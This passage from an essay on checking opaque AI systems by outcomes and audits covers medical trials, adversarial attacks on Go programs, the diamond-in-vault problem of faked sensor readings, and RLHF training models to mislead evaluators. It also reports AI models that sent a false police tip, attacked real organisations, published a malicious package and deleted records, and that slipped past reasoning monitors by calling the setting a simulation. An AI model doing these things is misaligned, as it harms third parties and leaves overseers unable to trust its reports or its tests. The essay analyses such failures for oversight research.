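Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to oppose a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. He argued that medicine already tolerates this kind of ignorance and that medical theories are often less reliable than the trials that test them.

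For many years surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. The researchers stopped it early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't. About half of drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail. London concludes that it is "a lethal prejudice" to always prefer simpler but less accurate systems.

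Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that an AI system benefits patients only through how doctors and patients interpret its output. A less accurate system that people can interpret might therefore do more good. This is plausible for a system that gives advice, but less so for a program that sets doses itself. A trial could settle the matter in either case, because if doctors misread an opaque system's advice, their patients' outcomes in the trial will be worse.

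Checking a system against old records is a much weaker test. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death than average. This matched the records because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that made the predictions true. So far the insulin program has passed only this kind of test.

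### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial tests what happens when people act on a system's output. MASAI, one of the largest such trials of medical AI, took place in the Swedish breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

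The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a good way to test an opaque system because the software doesn't influence what doctors diagnose a year later.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided beforehand to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. AI support narrowly met that standard, since the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase.

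Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers among the women in the trial, 82 against 93. That is accurate, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls it nonsignificant.

The evidence that AI support finds more cancers is better. Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Some cancers would never have harmed anyone, so finding more of them is not always good. But the panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a benefit.

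Even a very large trial can leave such questions open for years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. At that stage the researchers could say only that detection had not declined.

MASAI tested version 1.7 of the software, which had changed by the time the final results came out in January 2026. In a later comparison on past mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7, but it was no better at flagging interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but a hospital that installs it is relying on a trial of an older one. At least one radiologist also read every examination in the trial, so the trial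 gives no direct evidence of how the software would perform alone.

### What 300 clean trials show

The MASAI trial needed about 106,000 women to record 175 interval cancers. Counting rare failures takes a large sample, and a test with no failures can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose the committee tries the insulin program on 300 patients and nobody suffers a serious overdose. If the true risk for each patient is p, the chance that n patients all avoid an overdose is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that seriously overdoses one patient in a hundred would therefore have about a 4.9% chance of passing this test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

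Statisticians usually report the highest risk that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time. To find it, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the risk and n is the number of patients. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. The bound is 1% for 300 patients and 0.1% for 3,000.

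The bound means that if the risk were above 1%, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one overdose. It does not mean that the risk is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower. That chance would depend on how dangerous the program seemed before the test.

Small tests look weak by this standard. The doctors who rated Desman and colleagues' dosing system, described earlier, looked at plans for 20 patients. Even if all 20 plans had been safe, up to about 14% of the system's plans could still have been dangerous. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses requires about three million trials without one. If a single disaster would be intolerable, nobody can responsibly run those trials in the real world, and simulated trials help only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

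The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same population as later cases. If all 300 patients were on one ward, with the same nurses and the same routine, the calculation overstates what the committee has learned about other wards.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

A Go program can play an enormous number of games, and every game is scored correctly. By 2022, KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor and was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could find out which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

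An attacking program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring because KataGo did not respond in time. Yet the attacker otherwise played badly and lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs.

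Rings like this almost never came up in KataGo's training games, so its record contained very little information about them. A thousand straight wins in ordinary games would put its loss rate in such games below about 0.3%, but would put no limit on how often it loses to an opponent who steers every game towards its weak spot.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studied three ways to repair the flaw. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, after which KataGo never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the attacker won 92% of the time. A second attacker used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

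They next put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker beat the resulting version in 81% of games with less than 5% of its computing power, although it did worse when the defender searched more deeply. Finally, they built a program on a different kind of neural network, but it also lost to ring attacks. The defences made new attacks harder to find, but none removed the weakness.

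*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that combines two designs. On 24 prepared openings, the existing attack succeeded 24% of the time against this network and 70% of the time against a conventional one. But Tseng and colleagues had found that defences that hold against an old attacker can fail against a new one, so this result is only weak evidence of how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

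People still seem to be exploiting the flaw. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing as if they were stupid, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that this exploits a bug and is not a win on real strength. In normal play the programs remain far ahead. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that in July South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo with a two-stone head start, after losing the previous game badly on the same terms.

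Insulin patients are not trying to defeat the program, so the hospital has less to fear than KataGo's developer. But a new drug or an unusual group of patients could expose a similar weakness by accident. Testing would be even harder if an AI system could tell when it was being tested and behaved differently in real use. The committee could not solve this by running more tests, because the system would recognize each one as a test.

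### The diamond in the vault

A Go program cannot fake the final score. The report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) is built around a thought experiment in which an AI system can fake the result it is judged by. The system guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. Its owners cannot follow its long sequences of actions, so they count a plan as a success if the security camera shows the diamond at the end.

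If a system's plans are scored by whether a camera shows a diamond in place, a plan can get full marks by keeping thieves out or by letting the diamond be stolen and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. If the trick is easier than guarding the diamond, a search for high-scoring plans will tend to find the trick. Adding more cameras or a scale under the diamond would make cheating harder, but a capable enough system might find a way to fake all the instruments' readings at once.

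Christiano and his co-authors suppose that the system predicts what its actions will do, so it contains information about whether the diamond is still there. An obvious remedy is to train it to report this information. The owners would ask it about many situations in which they are sure of the answer, and reward correct replies.

The system could learn to report what its own predictions imply about the diamond, or to report what a person looking at the camera would believe. The two answers differ only when the camera has fooled the person. The owners cannot supply correct answers for those cases, because they don't know when they have been fooled. The report describes a way that each of a series of possible training methods could fail. Its standard is strict, since a method must work even in the worst case, and it does not show that real systems will usually learn to report what a person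 would believe.

The hospital could have a more ordinary version of the same problem. Suppose the insulin program also schedules the nurses' glucose readings, mostly for times when glucose is likely to be normal. The recorded time in range would rise although no patient was any better off. This could happen without the AI system that wrote the rules intending it, if the system tried many versions and kept the one with the highest score. A continuous glucose sensor that the program did not control would solve this particular problem, but someone would first have to think of using one.

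### Approval as the outcome

A person's approval is also a measurement, and an AI system's writing affects it directly. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, training may lead the model to write more of them.

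*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two fairly small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, using a reward model based either on people's judgements of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. The other wrote programs and earned its reward when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with about two simple tests.

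Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the answers came from before or after RLHF. The table gives the share of their judgements that were wrong and the share of wrong answers they accepted.

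| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, but the models barely became more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed every test an evaluator tried. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

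The paper presented this as an accidental result of ordinary training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). They examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have detected whether its answers were correct.

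The three critics then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. They also tried the newer model with the passages cut short and hidden from the reward model, as before. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect for programming.

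Wen's team replied that other developers also shorten texts, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read them. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned this, and they are right that readers would have assumed the training was normal practice. The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general.

These results are still relevant to an overseer who cannot check an answer, because a reward model without the passage cannot check one either. Such an overseer can reward only how convincing an answer sounds, and the original experiment suggests what training may then produce. The experiment cannot show that a model which knows the right answer would learn to argue for the wrong one, because its models mostly had no way to know the right answer. The programming results are stronger evidence, though they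 come from ten students and a single training setup.

### An answer key with mistakes in it

With a fixed answer key, a wrong answer earns no credit however persuasively the system argues for it, but someone has to write the key. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Each had an answer that was hard to guess, usually a number, so that a computer could grade it without reading the reasoning.

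OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and computing tools, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of under three dollars each. The researchers had initially marked several of these answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

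Mistakes in an answer key matter more as the system being graded improves. Suppose a key to 1,000 questions has 60 wrong answers, and a system gets those 60 questions right but 20 others wrong. The system is right 98% of the time but scores 92%, and the key is at fault in 60 of their 80 disagreements. A perfect system would score 94%, and a system could score higher only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes. If developers used the key to calculate training rewards, they would reward the system for reproducing them.

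Chandra and colleagues could correct their answer key because specialists could recheck the disputed calculations. Rechecking them required the kind of understanding that outcome-based evaluation is supposed to make unnecessary. Checking only disagreements also misses any mistake that the system and the key share.

The hospital would have the same problem if it graded the insulin program by how closely its doses matched those of senior doctors. Desman and colleagues' system recommended much lower doses on average in the cases where it disagreed most with clinicians. A committee that treated the clinicians' doses as correct would penalize the system for each difference, including any where the lower dose was better for the patient.

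## Auditing consequences after the fact

After the hospital starts using the insulin program, auditors can detect effects that the outcome score does not measure, such as harm to patients and staff whom the target does not cover. They can do this without knowing why the program's rules work, but they must recognise the harm and connect it to the program, and both can be hard.

### From record to remedy

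An audit starts with the hospital's log of each dose the program recommended, the readings it was based on, the dose the nurse gave and what happened to the patient. The auditors cannot study every case closely, so they draw a sample. A random sample is best because complaints cover only the harms that somebody has already noticed.

The auditors then ask what would have happened without the program. A patient whose glucose fell dangerously low might have had the same crisis under the old rules. The auditors can't observe the same patient under both sets of rules at once, so they look at similar patients, such as those on wards that switched later. If low glucose is more common under the new program, they look for the cause, which might be the dose, a late reading or a missed meal. The hospital can then correct the rules or return to the old ones, compensate anyone harmed, and penalise whoever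 was responsible. If an AI system was responsible, its developers can use the finding in training.

Auditing after the fact depends on the record, which can be incomplete for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that let about 50,000 contractors use the company's models without certain safety filters. The setting also turned off the logging of suspicious messages, so nobody could find those messages later without searching the raw transcripts.

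### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose that a share p of a system's actions are bad, and that auditors examine n actions chosen at random and recognise each bad one with probability d. The chance that an examined action is bad and the auditors recognise it is pd. The chance that they catch no bad actions in the sample is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

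The table works this out for a system that goes wrong once in a thousand actions (p = 0.1%).

| Share of bad actions the auditors recognise (d) | 1,000 examined | 10,000 examined | 30,000 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in ten | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| One in a hundred | 1% | 9.5% | 26% |

Incomprehension can lower d, the probability that auditors recognize a bad action when they examine it. The auditors never look at the mechanism, but they have to see that an effect is bad and that the action produced it. An auditor who doesn't know that a certain pattern of doses damages the kidneys will read the patient's chart and find nothing wrong. Auditors who miss nine bad actions in ten have to examine ten times as many cases to do as well as auditors who miss none.

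Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that auditors have an independent chance of recognising each bad action. The bad actions may all share one flaw, which the auditors either know how to recognise or do not. If there is a 10% chance that they do, auditors who check a sample of 1,000 will find the flaw about 6% of the time, and no sample size can raise that figure above 10%. More auditing helps when reviewers are careless or rushed, but does very little when they don't know how to recognise the flaw.

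One advantage of a shared flaw is that auditors may need to find it only once. A million doses at this error rate include about 1,000 bad ones, and a perfect audit of 1,000 doses will find one of them on average. If auditors trace that one to a mistake in the rules, correcting the rules prevents it from recurring. If the bad doses are unrelated, the other 999 go undetected. Real auditors will also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 1% of good doses, they will flag about ten good ones for every bad one in the sample, and someone has to investigate them all.

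Frequent faults are much easier to catch than rare ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set for the model Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a reviewer who could recognise the problem would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one case by reading ten runs.

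### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Professional auditors have long checked company accounts, so corporate fraud gives some idea of how much an established system misses. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators, not just on auditors, investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward.

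To estimate how many other frauds went undetected, the same three economists later used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. When the energy company Enron, an Andersen client, fell into scandal in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion too. They had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched for similar frauds among them. The economists counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies.

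Suppose, in round numbers, that fraud was detected at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients exposed all of it there, then ordinary scrutiny exposed a third of it. The economists' actual estimates ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on what they counted as fraud. Their best estimate was 33% (95% confidence interval, 24% to 45%).

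The assumption that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies is reasonable. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent on any of eight measures, and from 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of detected fraud. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed every fraud is probably false, but in that case ordinary scrutiny caught even less than a third of the fraud. A bigger weakness is that much of this fraud is only alleged, because companies usually settle such lawsuits before a verdict.

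The one-third figure reflects everyone who might expose a fraud over several years, not one auditor looking at one case, so it is not an estimate of d. It may also overstate how well people recognise wrongdoing, because the method counts only frauds that people could recognise once they looked hard enough. A scheme too clever for anyone to recognise would be missing from both groups. Accountants understood bookkeeping and still missed most of these frauds, because they lacked effort or motive or because somebody had hidden the evidence. An AI system can leave a far more complete record than a fraudster would, which should help, but auditors who do not understand the work they are auditing have little reason to expect a better detection rate.

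Penalties also deter less when detection is rare. If a fraud earns $1 million and the authorities catch a third of such frauds, the penalty has to exceed $3 million to make them unprofitable on average. The same arithmetic applies when developers train an AI system on audit findings. If they penalise only the bad actions that auditors recognise, the system may also learn to avoid those actions and continue the ones auditors miss.

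### Drugs after approval

With new drugs, the difficulty is usually time. A 2017 study in *JAMA* by Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined the 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. All had gone through trials before approval, but the FDA later had to act on new safety problems with 71 of them, or 32%. It issued 59 safety communications and added 61 boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and three products left the market. For half of the affected drugs, the first of these actions came more than 4.2 years after approval.

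The trials may have been careful and still missed these problems. By the rule of three, even if no patient in a trial of 3,000 suffers a particular harm, the trial cannot rule out that the harm affects one patient in 1,000, and a six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop. The problems were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated route, which allows approval based on earlier and less direct signs of benefit.

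The figure of 4.2 years measures the time until the regulator acted, and patients were taking the drugs throughout. It also covers only problems that somebody eventually found. But most of the drugs stayed on sale with a new warning, so the FDA evidently thought they were still worth having. Medicine accepts late detection because holding every drug back for another four years would deprive many patients of treatments that help them.

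### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports on a search for unplanned effects. It lists four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: running commands on servers by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around tokens or fees that protected data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

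In the case that drew most attention, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model submitted, which claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

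Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The harm was small because the police website had marked the message as spam and it never reached investigators.

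Anyone who read the model's log would have seen that an AI system had claimed to be a witness, so a lack of expertise did not cause this delay. Anthropic had the log but had not looked at that part of it, while the police had the message but could not know who had written it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the message in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. An audit can therefore take months to find even an obvious fault if one group holds the record, another bears the consequences, and neither is looking.

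Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing its training and built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tests are limited evidence that the tools would block new ones. Cutting off internet access is a stronger protection because it works even if nobody recognises a bad action.

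The report was also a company's account of its own models. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### What the first search missed

An earlier set of incidents at Anthropic shows how an audit's findings can change as it goes on. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during three cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fortune (2026) reported that the package was online for about an hour, that 15 real systems installed it, and that none of the affected organisations had noticed an intrusion before Anthropic told them.

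Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter which models, tests and dates the search had covered, and whether these incidents were the only ones. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. In terms of the formula, those transcripts had no chance of entering the sample, so the size of the sample did not indicate what it might have missed.

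Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, but its value still depends on how well the reviewer recognises trouble. Anthropic also tested a new set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real person could be harmed. An auditor who relies on the actor's own explanation can have a low d even when the record is complete.

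Anthropic had at first relied on those explanations too. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had written.

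### Causes that no single case reveals

Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients had an episode of dangerously low glucose under the old insulin rules and 3% do under the new ones. Of every 30 patients who have an episode under the new rules, 20 would have had one anyway. If the auditors do not know how the rules work, they may have no way to tell which ten the program harmed, however closely they study the charts. They can detect the harm only by comparing groups of patients, and they would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase by the usual statistical standard.

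AI systems give auditors an advantage here because they can be run again. The hospital could feed the same glucose readings to the old and new programs and see where their doses differ. Anthropic did something similar with its cybersecurity incidents, restarting a model partway through a transcript after changing the evidence it saw. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

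Running a system again can also show that its good behaviour was unreliable. A third model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, which looked like good judgement. When the researchers restarted it, it usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. These experiments showed which evidence influenced the models, but not why training had made them behave this way. Anthropic looked through its training data and found no single root cause.

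Rerunning the insulin program shows what dose the old rules would have given, but not how the patient would have responded.

### Effects nobody thought to look for

Auditors can search for unexpected harm by comparing everything the hospital routinely records, from infections to staff overtime. This covers more kinds of harm but produces false alarms. If the auditors compare 200 measures and treat any difference with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as a warning, they should expect about ten warnings even if the program has changed nothing. They can repeat the comparison on new patients to see which differences last, but that takes more time.

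Auditors can also ask the people affected. Employees and journalists exposed frauds that the official auditors had missed. A nurse may notice that the program keeps calling her away from other patients long before anyone finds it in the data. Drug regulators let doctors and patients report any suspected harm, including kinds that no trial had measured. Such reports are poor evidence of how common a harm is, because many people never report and some blame the wrong drug. But auditors can use them to decide where to look.

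Auditing consequences after the fact works less well when the people affected cannot tell that anything has happened. The organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed, and a patient whose recovery takes two days longer than it should would not know to report it.

### Whether late detection is good enough

A supporter of consequence audits can accept most of these problems and reply that finding faults late is tolerable if mistakes are small and reversible. The hospital could start by using the program for 100 patients, then move to 1,000 and 10,000, auditing after each stage and keeping the old program ready to take over.

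Suppose the program seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and the auditors check every patient. If they recognise every case of harm, they have about a 10% chance of catching the fault in the first stage and a 63% chance in the second, and they are almost certain to catch it in the third. Around 11 patients would be harmed if all three stages ran to the end, compared with 1,000 if hospitals nationwide had used the program on a million people. The committee can limit the harm in this way without understanding the rules.

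It depends on d, however. If the auditors recognise one case in ten, there is about a 33% chance that the program passes all three stages and goes into general use with its fault undiscovered. It also depends on how quickly the harm appears. A three-month stage cannot reveal damage that takes four years to appear, and a hospital that waited four years at each stage would hardly ever adopt anything. Some harms also appear only when use is widespread. If every hospital in a region relied on the same program, a single software failure could affect them all on the same night, and a trial on one ward would not reveal that risk.

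For some actions, even the first stage is too large. A hospital cannot bring back patients who die or make records private again once strangers have copied them. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked. Taking down the malicious software package after an hour stopped new installations, but by then the model had already used credentials from one of the 15 systems to enter a security company's database. A policy of learning from the first such event offers no protection if even one would be intolerable.

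An AI system could be allowed to act freely when its actions are reversible and be required to get approval for the rest, but someone would have to sort the actions beforehand by predicting their effects. Filling in a web form, for example, looks harmless, and Anthropic's instructions had not ruled it out. An overseer who cannot follow an action may not be able to tell whether its effects can be undone.

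Overseers can avoid some of that prediction by limiting what a system can do. If a program can only recommend doses, and a fixed maximum applies to each dose, a hospital can prevent a massive overdose without understanding the recommendations. But it must know which limits matter, and each limit may also block something useful. A limit on single doses would not stop a long series of slightly excessive ones, and a patient who needed an exceptionally large dose would have to wait for a doctor.

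## Human experts whose clients cannot judge their work

When a car starts again after a repair, the driver knows that it works but usually cannot tell whether it needed all the parts on the bill. Economists call the repair a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it and has to trust the seller. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category to an existing classification of search goods, such as clothing, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge once they have tried them.

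Medical treatment, legal work and financial advice are often credence goods too. Customers have long relied on experts who know more than they do, and economists have measured how often experts exploit this advantage.

### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) set out a simple model of these markets. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. An expert can find out, and then provides either a cheap treatment, which fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes either. Three of the four combinations of problem and treatment leave the customer satisfied, and only a customer who gets the cheap treatment for the major problem notices anything wrong.

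Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a broken cooler. Some cars need only a new gasket, while others need a whole new cooler. The mechanic can cheat in three ways, and liability and verifiability each prevent one of them. Liability means the mechanic must do a repair that fixes the car. Verifiability means the driver can check which repair the mechanic did, for instance by asking for the old part back.

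| Problem | Example | Does liability prevent it? | Does verifiability prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Fitting a gasket when the car needs a cooler | Yes | No |
| Overtreatment | Fitting a cooler when a gasket would do | No | No |
| Overcharging | Fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler | No | Yes |

Neither protection prevents overtreatment directly, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices can remove the incentive for it. Suppose a gasket repair costs the garage €50 and a new cooler costs it €250. If drivers can verify which job was done, the garage can charge €80 and €280. It then earns €30 either way and has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. Drivers can see this from the price list, so they should prefer garages that price this way.

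If the garage is liable but drivers can't verify the repair, it can charge a single price, say €130, for fixing any cooler problem. Fitting a needless cooler would then add €200 to its costs without bringing in more money. The garage would lose €120 on each car that really needed a new cooler, but if only one car in four did, it would still earn an average of €30 per car. This works only if the garage cannot turn away the cars that need new coolers.

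The result depends on the strong assumptions that all customers have the same chance of a major problem, value a repair equally, and go ahead with the treatment once they have the diagnosis. The model also assumes that an expert who earns the same either way will choose the right treatment. Equal profits remove a reason to cheat, but a mechanic may still lack a reason to inspect the car carefully.

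*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the model in a laboratory, where 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers under different rules. Liability greatly improved the results. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, although the model predicted it would work as well. Competition between sellers lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided too little. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference.

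One explanation is that people care about more than money. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later experiments in which altruism, envy and spite explained sellers' choices much better than pure selfishness did. A seller who earns the same from either treatment may still prefer one of them, sometimes to help the buyer and sometimes out of envy or spite.

### Undercover customers

Real markets offer plenty of suggestive evidence of cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. But the difference might arise because doctors are healthier or more reluctant to have surgery. To measure cheating, researchers need to know what the customer needed, so several teams have sent out undercover customers with problems the researchers already understood.

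In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) studied taxis in Athens. Five researchers took 348 rides on 16 routes, usually in groups of three who travelled between the same places at almost the same time. One passenger only named the destination, in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. A hidden GPS device recorded each route so that the researchers could calculate the correct fare.

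*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) found that taxi drivers took English-speaking and Greek-speaking strangers on detours about twice as long as the ones they took with apparent locals. They overcharged about 22% of the English speakers but only 6% of the Greek-speaking strangers, who presumably knew the fares because the same rules apply throughout Greece. So drivers tended to cheat passengers on whatever the passengers seemed not to know. About 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged, though the paper stresses that most provided an honest service.

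Customers may also be easy to cheat because they have no reason to check. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took identical computers, whose only problem was the same faulty memory, to 61 Austrian repair shops. They told some shops that they would pay for the repair themselves and others that insurance would cover it. The average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it, according to *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), a summary from the University of Cologne.

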